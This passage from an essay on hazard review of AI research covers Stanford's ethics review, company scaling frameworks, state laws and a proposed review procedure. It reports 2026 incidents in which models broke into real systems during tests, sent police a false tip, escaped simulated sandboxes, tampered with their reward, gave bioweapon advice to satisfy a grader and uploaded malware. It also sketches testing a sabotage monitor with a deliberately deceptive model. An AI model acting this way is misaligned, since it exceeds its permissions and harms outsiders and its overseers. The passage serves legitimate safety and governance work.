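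### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has the best-documented scheme for reviewing the wider effects of AI research in advance. Its Ethics and Society Review holds back grants from a large AI institute at the university until researchers have completed the process. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how they designed the scheme and ran it for a year:

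1. Researchers submit a statement with their grant proposal. It describes the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, gives principles for reducing those risks, and shows how the project applies them.
2. The institute judges the proposals on merit and passes on the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see the comments but not the ratings.
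4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying or difficult projects and decides which teams must reply.
5. Those teams answer the comments, in writing or in conversation with the panel's chairs, sometimes more than once.
6. The panel sends its recommendation to the institute, which makes the final decision.

The principles in the first step were added later. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, but the panel wanted to know what they would do about it.

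In its first year, the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked for replies on all the large grants and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. As with the asthma trial that 44 IRBs approved, these approvals are no evidence that the panel could tell a dangerous project from a safe one. Its members disagreed about how readily to recommend rejection, and at least one wanted to veto several projects.

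Two of the small projects raised similar fears of surveillance, but the panel required a reply from only one team. The first team wanted to build models that interpret satellite and other remote-sensing data for environmental purposes. It argued that authoritarian states already had the data to build such models themselves. The panellists doubted this, but only suggested further precautions. The second team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, and had promised to take privacy seriously without saying how. After the panel made it reply, the team eventually agreed to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper. The panel treated the teams differently because the first had at least made specific commitments, but another panel could reasonably have demanded an answer from both.

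Bernstein and colleagues sorted the issues in the 35 small projects into themes. The table shows the six most common themes. The last column gives the number of issues that panellists raised but the researchers had not.

| Issue | Projects in which researchers raised it | Projects in which panellists added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
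| Involving affected people in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Panellists added issues to 26 of the 35 projects, and a review that relied on researchers' own statements would have missed these. For example, panellists added dual use almost as often as researchers raised it. But 18 of the 26 teams did not have to reply, and there is no record of how many acted on the panel's comments.

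People from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey about the review, and 58% of them said it had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, although 37% of those who had not had to reply to the panel would do so only if the grant required it. Interviews with 16 researchers suggest a more modest effect, since four could name a concrete change to their project and six expected changes later. Even a review before funding can come too late. One researcher said the panel's advice concerned data that the team had already collected.

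Bernstein and colleagues think different panellists would probably show a similar level of concern about the same proposal, but they did not measure agreement between panellists, and they call for a study of agreement on specific concerns. The kappa of 0.96 in their paper measures how closely two of the researchers agreed when sorting the written comments into themes after the panel had finished, not how closely panellists agreed. Measuring agreement between panellists would take little work, because at least two of them rated every proposal before the panel met.

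The survey cannot replace that test, because each team meets only one panel. A team may find the review helpful and volunteer to return even if a second panel would have given it quite different advice.

The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme also tied ethics review to funding. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants filled in a checklist of ethics issues, after which two or more outside experts screened proposals in line for a grant. At the European Research Council, staff first checked proposals with no immediate ethics issue to decide whether they needed the full screening. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which support researchers' training and mobility, sent most proposals straight to the experts, so the same project could face an extra filter under one scheme but not the other. Stanford may need a filter too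 if its scheme grows. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a first check by staff or junior researchers would halve the number of proposals faculty have to read. However, as with conference flags, a hazard that the first reader overlooks would never reach a specialist.

### How companies review their models

Some companies had research-ethics programmes before Stanford did. Microsoft set one up in 2013, and according to Bernstein and colleagues it considers effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals. DeepMind's *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (2022) describes an internal committee that met every two weeks to assess projects, papers and collaborations. Committees like these can examine a single piece of research, whereas the safety frameworks that AI companies now publish mainly cover models. The frameworks set out which abilities would make a model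 dangerous and what protection it would then need.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, covers four such abilities. The first two are helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and replacing the rare experts needed to invent new ones. The third is being able to sabotage important work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The last is automating research, above all AI research. The company reviews these risks as follows:

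1. Every three to six months, its own experts assess the risks and draft a report. The report covers released models and some that only staff use, including any that carry out large-scale research on their own.
2. Other employees look for weaknesses in the draft. Outside experts usually comment as well.
3. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release should go ahead.
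4. They send the report and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Both must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other developers already create.

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The trust can also request one. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they must say publicly where they disagree with its main claims. These reviews could therefore produce a published record of two separate judgements of the same risk, which is rare in this field. A yearly outside check covers whether Anthropic followed its own procedures,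 but not whether its decisions were right.

McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, wants outsiders involved because a company may gain from a study that is not in its participants' interests, and because people who have signed a confidentiality agreement may be afraid to report harm. A company has the same conflict of interest when it judges a model it hopes to sell.

Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research shows how much a written rule can leave to judgement. One way to cross it is for AI progress to become twice as fast, for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, a company's models normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale each year, so doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Reviewers may still disagree about how fast progress would have been without AI's help. The policy also counts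 a doubling that the company only expects, so reviewers have to agree on a forecast too.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two statements Anthropic made about this threshold. In the technical report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that the model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In a company filing the next day, it said that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the first statement concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research. But the July policy makes outside review depend on whether a *model* has crossed the threshold, so careful readers could disagree about whether the requirement now applies.

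Other companies divided the work similarly. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of internal safety leaders reviewed the evidence about a model and advised the company's leadership, which made the decision. A model with "high" capability needed safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needed them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a review of the safety case before the company released a model that had reached a critical capability level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covered large-scale internal use.

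These frameworks can also change quickly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace. In late November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong. However, holding back a release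 does not make a company's internal experiments safe, because models can do damage while staff are still testing them.

### Reviewing experiments inside a company

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review that takes place before staff start using a model internally. This review happens before release, but it still leads to a decision about a model. A review of experiments would instead cover what a team is about to do with the model, on which computers and with what precautions.

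Anthropic does something closer to this with the tasks it uses in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward for success. If the task setting, called an environment, lets the model cheat, the model may learn to cheat elsewhere. In spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze changes for about a month in April, rebuilt its review process, and required a new certificate for every repaired environment before using it in training again. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

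Automated monitors raised some of the flags, and people decided what to do about them. In some cases, reviewers wrongly dismissed a flag as a false alarm, which left a flawed environment in use for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing flags. It does not report how often reviewers wrongly dismissed flags, or how often two reviewers would reach the same decision about the same environment. Its scaling policy does not require anyone to measure agreement between reviewers. With this many flagged environments, the company could easily measure it by having a second person review a random sample without seeing the first decision.

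### Questions that the 2026 tests should have faced

Several accidents in 2026 happened during research meant to reduce risk. Before releasing a model, Anthropic has outside specialists test how well it can break into computer systems. The model must find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network, and it runs without the safeguards that would normally block an attack. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which models doing such exercises broke into real systems. The models had been falsely told that they had no internet access.

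The following table turns these incidents, and others from the same months, into questions for a reviewer.

| What happened | Question to ask beforehand |
|---|---|
| A test that should have been offline was connected to the internet | Who will confirm, before each run, that the test is sealed off? |
| The instructions did not say which systems the model could attack, and one invented target had the same name as a real company | Which systems are in scope, and could the model confuse any of them with a real one? |
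| A model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Can the model solve the task within the rules, and can it stop if it cannot? |
| British government testers left internet access on deliberately | Does the test need the internet, and who can stop a run that goes wrong? |
| A model practising on live web pages sent the police a false tip | Could the model send anything to a real person or agency? |
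| The police learned of the tip months later | Who will read the logs, how soon, and who will warn anyone affected? |

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open network connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. A competent reviewer at each organisation could have approved the plan, believing that the other organisation would check the network. A named person should have been responsible for that check. Biosafety committees address the same problem by inspecting a laboratory's containment instead of relying on the protocol's description of it.

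The British test raises a different problem, because the plan included the internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. A reviewer could have asked the testers to try a few runs first, with someone watching and able to intervene. If each run had a 9 in 43 chance of going wrong, five trial runs would have had a 69% chance of revealing the problem, and ten a 90% chance.

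Trial runs would have been much less useful for the tests that were meant to be offline. Anthropic first found three of the incidents by searching 141,006 runs, and only six of those runs were involved. At that rate, 1,000 trial runs would have had about a 4% chance of including such a run. The rate was presumably higher in the tests with the faulty connection, but checking the connection directly would have been quicker and more certain.

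A reviewer who considered only hacking would have missed the risk that Anthropic's Claude would send the police a false tip. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The plan may have looked harmless because most pages are, but a random selection from the live web will eventually include a form that someone takes seriously. The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists related behaviour, such as getting around a fee or an access token to reach data. Before an experiment on live websites, a reviewer should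 therefore ask what the model may do when a site refuses it something.

Anthropic has since adopted many of these checks and asked its testing partners to do the same. Testers must confirm that the test environment is isolated, check that the task has a solution, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor each run as it happens. Before the test, partners should also have the model try to escape from the environment, under close supervision and without internet access. Such checks are easier to think of after an accident, and a reviewer in January 2026 might have missed some of them, but that reviewer would have needed no special foresight to ask whether a supposedly offline test was really offline.

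### Results that serve both safety and capabilities

A rule that reserved close scrutiny for capabilities research would have exempted the tests above, which were safety research. It would also require reviewers to tell the two kinds of research apart.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed questions that researchers could answer about their own projects, including how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, how it might hasten dangerous developments, and whether it makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers already pursue. The aim is to weigh a project's effects on safety against its effects on capabilities. A method that makes a model better at everything will also reduce some dangerous mistakes, but this alone would not make it a safety method in their sense. A way to detect when a model is lying without changing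 its other abilities would have a much better claim to being one.

The balance is hard to estimate, as a recent Anthropic experiment shows. To find out how cheating in training affects a model, researchers trained one on 80 environments where cheating was possible. They then tested it in simulations where another model produced the results of its actions, so it could not affect real systems. The model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated companies, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Other Anthropic models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

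Developers can use this result to find and remove training tasks that make models dangerous. Removing them probably also makes models more capable, since a model that cannot cheat has to learn the task. The experiment itself was hazardous, because the researchers had to create a model prone to causing harm. Whether or not the project counts as safety research, a reviewer would want to know who could use that model, how the team protected it from theft, and what happened to it afterwards.

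Publication can also help both defenders and attackers. Anthropic released the full record of an incident in which a model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the main public software library for the Python programming language, so that other researchers could build on its analysis. Defenders can study the model's stated justifications and the warning signs it failed to act on. An attacker might learn from the same record how the model obtained an email address that PyPI had not blocked. Anthropic published the record after the incident was over and those affected had been notified, which probably reduced the risk.

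The flaw-finding test has the same mixture. Two reviewers asked to judge its overall balance might weigh the scores, the list of flaws and the steering software very differently. Judging each output separately, as in component analysis, would help show where they disagree. No published study seems to have measured how closely reviewers agree on questions like Hendrycks and Mazeika's.

### State laws on frontier developers

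GovAI notes that company frameworks have become a foundation for regulation, including in California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

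These laws only partly cover research. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally, so the law can apply to a model before the public has access to it. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In most cases, developers must report an incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if such a catastrophe occurs. They must also report a model that deceives them in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. On a plain reading, the false police tip would not qualify, and the malicious software probably would not either. A regulator that relied on mandatory reports might therefore never learn about the kinds of accident most useful to people planning the next test.

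None of the three laws requires a board to approve an experiment before it starts. The duties on large developers would also not cover a university group like the one running the flaw-finding test, even if it used one of their models. The Illinois audits may at least show whether companies follow the procedures they publish. An audit of Anthropic's compliance with its scaling policy would check decisions about models, but the company would still largely decide how to review individual experiments.

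## A review procedure drawn from the evidence

A company or conference that sets up hazard review must decide how much its reviewers should agree. Most researchers who found that boards disagreed treated the disagreement as a fault, but some ethicists defend it.

### Whether boards should agree

In *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019), Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan describe a dilemma for people who regularly make complex moral decisions. They can follow an algorithm, a fixed rule that gives the same answer whoever applies it, but must ignore many things that matter morally. Or they can use discretion to take those things into account, and accept some inconsistency. Friesen and colleagues compare ethics review with criminal sentencing and argue for discretion, with safeguards to limit the inconsistency.

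If every board had to refuse the release of any software that helps a model find exploitable flaws, the boards would agree about the steering software in the flaw-finding test. But they would refuse to release it even after maintainers had repaired all two hundred programs, or when anyone could already download something better. Discretion can lead to inconsistency, however, as in sentencing, where two judges can give very different sentences in the same case.

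The chair of a research ethics committee in Harrow, London, doubts that consistency is possible or desirable. In *Should research ethics committees be told how to think?*, the chair describes a study that carried a very small risk of death for healthy volunteers. Some members wanted to protect the volunteers, some wanted to help the research go ahead, and others were torn. The committee refused the study on a split vote, and the chair accepts that another committee might have approved it. The chair argues that if every committee applied the same formula, a bureaucrat could do the job, and whoever wrote the formula would decide the outcome.

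In Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?*, Griffen Allen defends local differences between review boards. A board that mainly reviews research on soldiers and one that reviews research on elderly people may reasonably give different weight to the risk that participants lose the ability to do strenuous exercise.

These arguments work best for risks to participants, who, unlike strangers, can learn about a study and decline to join. If an attacker uses the steering software to shut down a hospital, the harm to its patients is the same wherever the board that approved the release sits. Even for participants, local differences matter less than they seem. The law professor Coleman, in *Rationalizing Risk Assessment in Human Subject Research*, points out that the risk of a painful rash from a new psoriasis drug is unlikely to vary across the country, although the best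 way to explain it to participants might. People exposed to the same risk therefore have a strong claim to the same limit on it.

Boards that share a limit on risk can still reach different verdicts. A different verdict is justified if the projects or the people at risk differ in a relevant way, for instance if only one group has warned the maintainers. It is arbitrary if it depends on who happened to read the plan or what the board had dealt with the month before. Boards may also disagree about how much risk to strangers a piece of knowledge is worth. That disagreement is neither justified in this way nor arbitrary, because reasonable people may never settle it, but an organisation can choose one limit for all its panels and let them decide how to meet it. Rosenfeld suggests that boards routinely monitor their own consistency and require a clear rationale for each inconsistency. This would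 expose arbitrary differences while still allowing justified ones.

### The steps and their evidence

The following procedure would suit a company, university or conference that handles many projects. Most projects get only a quick check, and a panel reviews the rest.

| Step | Evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Two people screen each project separately, and either can send it to a panel | Partly tested | The duplicated NeurIPS papers |
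| 2. A form names each harm, who could cause it and how | Inferred from other fields | Job interviews and trials in medical publishing |
| 3. Panel members rate the risk privately before they discuss it | Inferred from other fields | Research on how groups decide |
| 4. The panel compares its ratings with a stated limit | Untested | Nuclear regulation |
| 5. The panel writes down its reasons, including for approvals | Untested | Courts and government agencies |
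| 6. Staff keep a searchable file of decisions | Untested | Courts and a few ethics boards |
| 7. Researchers can appeal, and some approvals get a second look | Untested | Courts |
| 8. Some projects go to two panels, and staff plant test cases | Tested for measuring disagreement, not for reducing it | British ethics committees and the GAO's invented device |

"Untested" means nobody seems to have measured the step's effect on research review, even if some boards already use it. Nobody has tested the whole sequence either, so an organisation that adopts it should treat the first year as a trial.

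### Screening and the form

The two screeners should have different backgrounds, for example one in the technical field and the other in security or misuse. Neither sees the other's answer, and each writes a sentence explaining any flag, since ACL found that flags without reasons were hard to use. A flag from either screener sends the project to the panel, although a similar rule at NeurIPS would have nearly doubled the number of papers sent to specialists.

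Two screeners can miss the same hazard, so a specialist should read a random sample of the projects that neither flagged. If a sample of 60 contains no serious hazard, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unflagged projects have one. Among 450 unflagged projects, that could still leave about 22 with a serious hazard.

Researchers whose project goes to the panel fill in a form. For each harm, they describe the damage, who or what could cause it, and the chain of events from the project to the damage. They then list their precautions. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene and colleagues recommend asking reviewers for similar explanations, because scores alone do not show what a reviewer is imagining. Two reviewers might both give the flaw-finding test a risk of 4 out of 5, one because the model could stray onto a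 live server and the other because criminals could reuse the software. A sealed network would address the first risk, but the second would require limits on release.

Staff should attach background facts so that panel members do not have to guess them. Greene and colleagues suggest covering how often similar projects succeed, what precautions cost, who might misuse the results and what the key terms mean. An AI panel would also need to know what freely downloadable models can already do. Someone must check the researchers' answers, because checklists in medical publishing did little when nobody compared the answers with the text.

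Some questions don't need to go to a panel every time. In the iGEM study, reviewers recommended tighter biosecurity for the psilocybin project more than 80% of the time, and Greene and colleagues suggest making recommendations with that much agreement the default. For AI research, an organisation could require a sealed network for every test of hacking ability unless the team applies for an exception. This would leave the panel more time for harder questions.

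### Private ratings and the size of a panel

Panel members need time to form their own views. *Ethical Opinions in Research Ethics Committees* recommends sending members the documents at least five working days before a meeting, so that they do not form their positions under social pressure. In the procedure proposed here, each member also submits a written estimate of every risk, with reasons, before hearing anyone else's.

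At the meeting, every member presents their first thoughts in full before the debate starts. Greene and colleagues draw this advice from research on group decisions and did not test it in their own study. Hearing from everyone first gives the panel all the available information, makes members less likely to fix on the first idea they hear, and makes it harder for confident or senior people to dominate. Rosenfeld adds that boards could regularly survey members on whether they feel heard.

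A panel cannot discuss a concern that none of its members has. If a share *p* of all suitable reviewers hold a view, a randomly chosen panel of *n* people includes at least one of them with this probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Panel size | View held by 25% | View held by 12.5% | View held by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 49% | 23% |
| 11 | 96% | 77% | 43% |
| 23 | 99.9% | 95% | 69% |

A panel needs 11 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one who holds a view shared by a quarter of reviewers. It needs 23 if one in eight reviewers hold the view, and 59 if one in twenty do. Like the earlier figures for dual-use panels, these assume that panel members are chosen at random.

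Few organisations could hold a useful meeting of 23 people, but most of the 23 could give their opinions in writing instead. Suppose reading a plan takes an hour and the meeting takes two. If all 23 read the plan and met, they would use 69 hours of staff time. If all 23 read it but only five met, and the other 18 each spent 15 minutes writing down their main concern, the total would be 37.5 hours. The panel would see the same range of first opinions in little more than half the time, though it would lose whatever the 18 might have added in discussion. Even 37.5 hours is too much for routine projects, so collecting wider written opinions makes sense mainly where the possible harm is severe.

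More reviewers also make the average rating steadier. Reliability can take the form of a correlation between the scores that two reviewers give to the same set of projects, where 0 means that the scores are unrelated and 1 that they match perfectly apart from level and spread. If single reviewers have a reliability of *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* independent reviewers:

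*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nobody has measured *r* for hazard review of AI research. If it were 0.3, the average of three reviewers' ratings would have a reliability of 0.9 / 1.6, or 0.56. With five reviewers it would be 0.68, and with ten it would be 0.81. Adding two people to a single reviewer therefore raises reliability more than adding five to a panel of five. Members who have heard one another's views no longer give independent ratings, which is another reason to collect ratings before discussion.

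Averaging reviewers' estimates does not remove an error they all share. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, but all the reviewers wrongly believe that attackers already have better software. Their estimates centre on 4%, with a standard deviation of two points. One reviewer's average squared error is 40, of which 36 comes from the shared mistake and 4 from scatter. Averaging five reviewers' estimates reduces the scatter term to 0.8 and the total to 36.8. With a hundred reviewers, the total is 36.04. The panel's estimate becomes very consistent but stays about six points too low. Correcting it requires a reviewer who doubts the shared belief or a fact that contradicts it.

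### A limit on risk

The organisation, not the panel, sets the limit on each project's risk. It can start from the total harm it would accept. A company whose panel reviews 50 projects a year, each with a 1% chance of seriously harming outsiders, should expect one such accident every two years. If it would accept only one every twenty years, the limit has to be 0.1% per project. The company also has to define "serious", for example as any injury or more than $1 million in damage.

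Reviewers can't reliably tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. Coleman suggests that IRBs compare a procedure with ones they have already assessed, and ask whether it is more risky, less risky or about the same. An AI panel could do this with cases on file, then use numerical estimates mainly to find where its members disagree.

In the first round, the panel compares its average estimate with the limit, so one alarmed member has a lot of influence. If four members say 0.05% and the fifth says 50%, the average is about 10%, and the panel has to find out what the fifth member knows or believes. After checking the facts, everyone rates the project again, this time with its precautions. The panel then uses the median, the middle estimate, so that one person cannot hold up a project indefinitely. Any member whose estimate is still above the limit records a dissent.

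Panels may ignore a limit that appears only in a policy document. Trace and Kolstoe report that in five of the Shared Ethical Debate exercises, the administrator found no explicit reference to official guidance in the committees' reviews, even though guidance on the topics existed. The rating sheet should therefore show the limit next to the space for each estimate.

The panel can require a precaution that imposes little burden without settling how large the risk is. Greene and colleagues recommend developing less burdensome precautions for this reason. For example, two members who put the danger of an internet connection at 0.1% and 10% can agree to unplug the cable if the test can run without it.

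### Reasons, past decisions and appeals

US rules require IRBs to record why they refused a study or demanded changes, but not why they approved one, unless members disagreed about something. Coleman finds this ironic, because only an approved study can hurt anyone. Members may also raise no disagreement because nobody read the protocol carefully. He argues that writing an opinion helps even if few people read it, since authors often find gaps in their argument as they write.

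The panel's written record of its decision on an AI project would usually need only half a page. It lists the harms the panel considered, its estimates, the conditions it set and the fact most likely to change its mind. When two principles conflict, such as openness and the safety of strangers, the panel also explains how it weighed them, as *Ethical Opinions in Research Ethics Committees* recommends.

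Staff then add the decision to a searchable file. The form can ask applicants for the reference number of any similar earlier project, to help the panel find it. Reitemeier, an ethics board member, suggests this in *Consistency is latest buzzword in IRB reviews* because members may not remember the last similar study. Applicants have an incentive to pick cases that ended well for them, so staff should also search the file.

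An entry should include what happened after the approval. Coleman describes experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which researchers took patients with schizophrenia off their medication. One patient killed himself, and another hitchhiked to Washington to try to assassinate the president. The publicity led some IRBs to allow such studies only in hospital. With a shared file, boards could also learn from accidents that never reach the press.

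Past decisions should guide a panel without binding it. Coleman notes that if they were binding, the first board to face a question would decide it for every board of equal rank. He would instead require boards to state when they depart from their own earlier approach and explain why, as US agencies must in formal rulings. He also warns that people are drawn to superficial similarities. Two projects that both "test a model's hacking ability" may have little in common if one runs on a sealed computer and the other on the open internet.

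Organisations also differ in the grounds for appeal they allow. Under the University of Westminster's *Research Ethics Appeals Procedure* (2024), a researcher can appeal only on the ground that a committee's procedures were materially irregular. This prevents endless argument, but it leaves no remedy if a committee follows every procedure and still misjudges the risk. Hazard panels should also allow appeals on the substance of their decisions.

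Usually only researchers whose projects were refused have a reason to appeal, so appeals would gradually make decisions more lenient. Coleman therefore suggests that a higher body also review some approvals, such as those with a set number of dissenting votes or those in sensitive categories. For a panel of five, two dissents might be enough. The higher body should rate the project before reading the panel's reasons, then read them before deciding. This keeps its first rating independent and still lets its final decision draw on what the panel found.

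### Checking the panels

Every few months, staff send some projects to a second panel that does not know about the first. Allen would like boards to review one another's work routinely so they can discuss why they differ. Each panel should name its one or two decisive reasons so that staff can compare reasons as well as verdicts.

A small number of projects gives only a rough estimate of how often two panels agree. If they give the same verdict on 15 of 20 projects, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement runs from 51% to 91%. With 75 out of 100, it would still run from 65% to 83%. An organisation with few projects should pool several years of results before it reports a kappa, but it can learn from a single disagreement immediately. At Ohio State University, according to Relias Media, a policy committee discusses widespread inconsistencies and decides how the boards should handle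 the issue in future.

Duplicate reviews cannot show whether both panels are wrong, so staff also plant test cases with a known fault. One might describe an "offline" test whose setup instructions include downloading a file during the run. A panel that approves it has missed that the computer needs an internet connection. Reviewers should agree in advance to occasional unannounced tests, as the committees in the WHEAT exercise did. One year's results would show which faults need attention, but they would not justify ranking the panels, because a panel that catches seven of ten planted faults could have a true detection rate anywhere between 35% and 93%.

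### A safety project before it starts

In this invented case, a team at an AI company wants to test a monitor, a program that watches AI agents for signs of sabotage. The team plans to train a copy of the company's model to hide flaws in software, let it work on a copy of the company's code, and count how many flaws the monitor catches.

The screener from the research side sees a safety project with no outside users and doesn't flag it. The screener from security does, because the plan leaves open whether the model could reach the company's real code. The project goes to a panel of five, and the team names three harms on the form:

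- The model could insert a hidden flaw into a product that customers use.
- Someone could steal the model and use it for real sabotage.
- Someone could use the published training data to build a similar model.

The members privately estimate the chance that the first harm will occur and be serious at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 20% and 30%. The average is about 10%, a hundred times the company's limit of 0.1%. When they present their reasons, they learn that the three lowest estimates were based on the belief that the test computer is isolated. The other two members know that copies of the company's code often contain working passwords.

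An engineer can check this, so the panel does not need to debate it. She finds a password that would let the model change the real code. The team agrees to remove all passwords, run the test on a computer with no outside connection, and have a named person confirm both before each run. The panel's second estimates are 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.5%, with a median of 0.05%. One member's estimate is still above the limit, and that member records a dissent.

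To reduce the risk of theft, the panel requires the team to keep the model on that computer and delete it when the test ends. Two members think theft is very unlikely, but they accept the condition because it takes almost no effort to meet. With these conditions, the median estimate for the second harm is also below the limit.

The panel decides on publication separately. The team may publish the monitor's results but must return to the panel before releasing the training data, when everyone will know how well the data worked. The file entry records the model's abilities at the time, the password and the dissent. If a later team wants to train a model to misbehave, staff can find the case and check for passwords first.

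### A capabilities project after it ends

The second invented case is a conference paper on a method that cuts the cost of training a model by 90%. The work is complete, and the authors have already posted a description of the method online. They plan to release their code at the conference.

One screener considers the paper ordinary efficiency research. The other flags it because the method might let a criminal group afford a model without safeguards. The conference has thousands of papers and can't hold a meeting for each flag, so three specialists send in written opinions. They put the chance that the method leads to serious harm within two years at 0.05%, 1% and 20%.

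All three understand the paper in the same way, but they disagree about whether somebody else would soon have published the method and whether criminals would train a model when they could download one. These questions, unlike the one about the password, can't be settled in two weeks. The file contains a dozen efficiency papers that the conference accepted without conditions, but they are little help because the largest saving among them was 15%.

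The chairs then ask how much risk the conference's own decision would add. Refusing the paper would not remove the description from the internet, but the conference can still influence the release of the code, particularly the settings for very large training runs. The authors offer to publish code that reproduces the result on small models and to share the large-scale settings only with researchers who ask for them. The specialists now estimate the added risk at 0.01%, 0.05% and 2%. The median is below the conference's limit, which is also 0.1%, so the chairs accept the paper on the condition that the authors release the code this way. Because one of only three specialists dissents, a second group examines the approval.

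The safety project faced the stricter conditions, but a rule based on labels would have imposed them on the capabilities project instead. The company's panel could change the experiment itself, while the conference could influence only part of what its authors released. The conference also considered only the risk that publication would add, which authors can make look small by posting everything before they submit. A conference cannot prevent this on its own, but it could ask authors for the verdict of any earlier review, which would give universities and funders a reason to conduct one before the work begins.

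### Delay

Ethics boards have a record of long delays. IFP, a science policy think tank, found that institutional review boards (IRBs) had delayed some important studies for over a year, and one for two and a half years. It blames bureaucratic inertia rather than real ethical concerns. A slow hazard review could also do harm by delaying safety research.

To estimate this procedure's workload, suppose an organisation has 500 projects a year. Two screeners each spend 20 minutes on every project and flag 5% of them. If their flags overlap only by chance, 49 projects go to a panel of five, whose members each spend three hours on a project. A second panel reviews five of those 49, and a specialist spends an hour on each of 60 unflagged projects.

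| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Screening 500 projects twice | 333 |
| Panel reviews of 49 projects | 735 |
| Second panel for 5 projects | 75 |
| Reading 60 unflagged projects | 60 |
| Total | 1,203 |

That is about 2.4 hours per project, or roughly two-thirds of a full-time job in total, excluding administration and the researchers' own time. Most projects would wait only for the two screeners, who could have a deadline of a few days. Projects that go to the panel would take longer, and the organisation should watch the slowest ones. Rosenfeld warns that an average review time doesn't show whether delays come from complex studies or from one type of study, and recommends examining the full range of times and the outliers.

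### Secrecy

A company may not want outsiders to read about its unreleased models, and a form that explains how a project could cause harm might help an attacker. Legal worries also discourage candour. Rosenfeld reports that concerns about privacy and liability have led IRBs to keep minimal minutes. A company's lawyers could easily advise hazard panels to do the same, leaving a file of verdicts without usable reasons.

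A company can be open about its reviews without showing everything to everyone. *Opening Closed Doors* (2021) divides IRB transparency into three questions: to whom, about what, and by what means. A company could show complete records to its panels and to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement. It could share short summaries of accidents and precautions with other developers. It could also publish how many projects it reviewed, how often two panels agreed and how many planted faults the panels caught. These figures would not reveal any project, and the public would learn more from them than from a statement that the company takes safety seriously.

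This would not fully satisfy Allen, who wants boards' decisions to be open to public comment. He argues that variation looks arbitrary to outsiders when they cannot see the reasons for it. For the most dangerous projects, however, a public explanation could add to the harm the review is supposed to prevent.

### Choosing a lenient board

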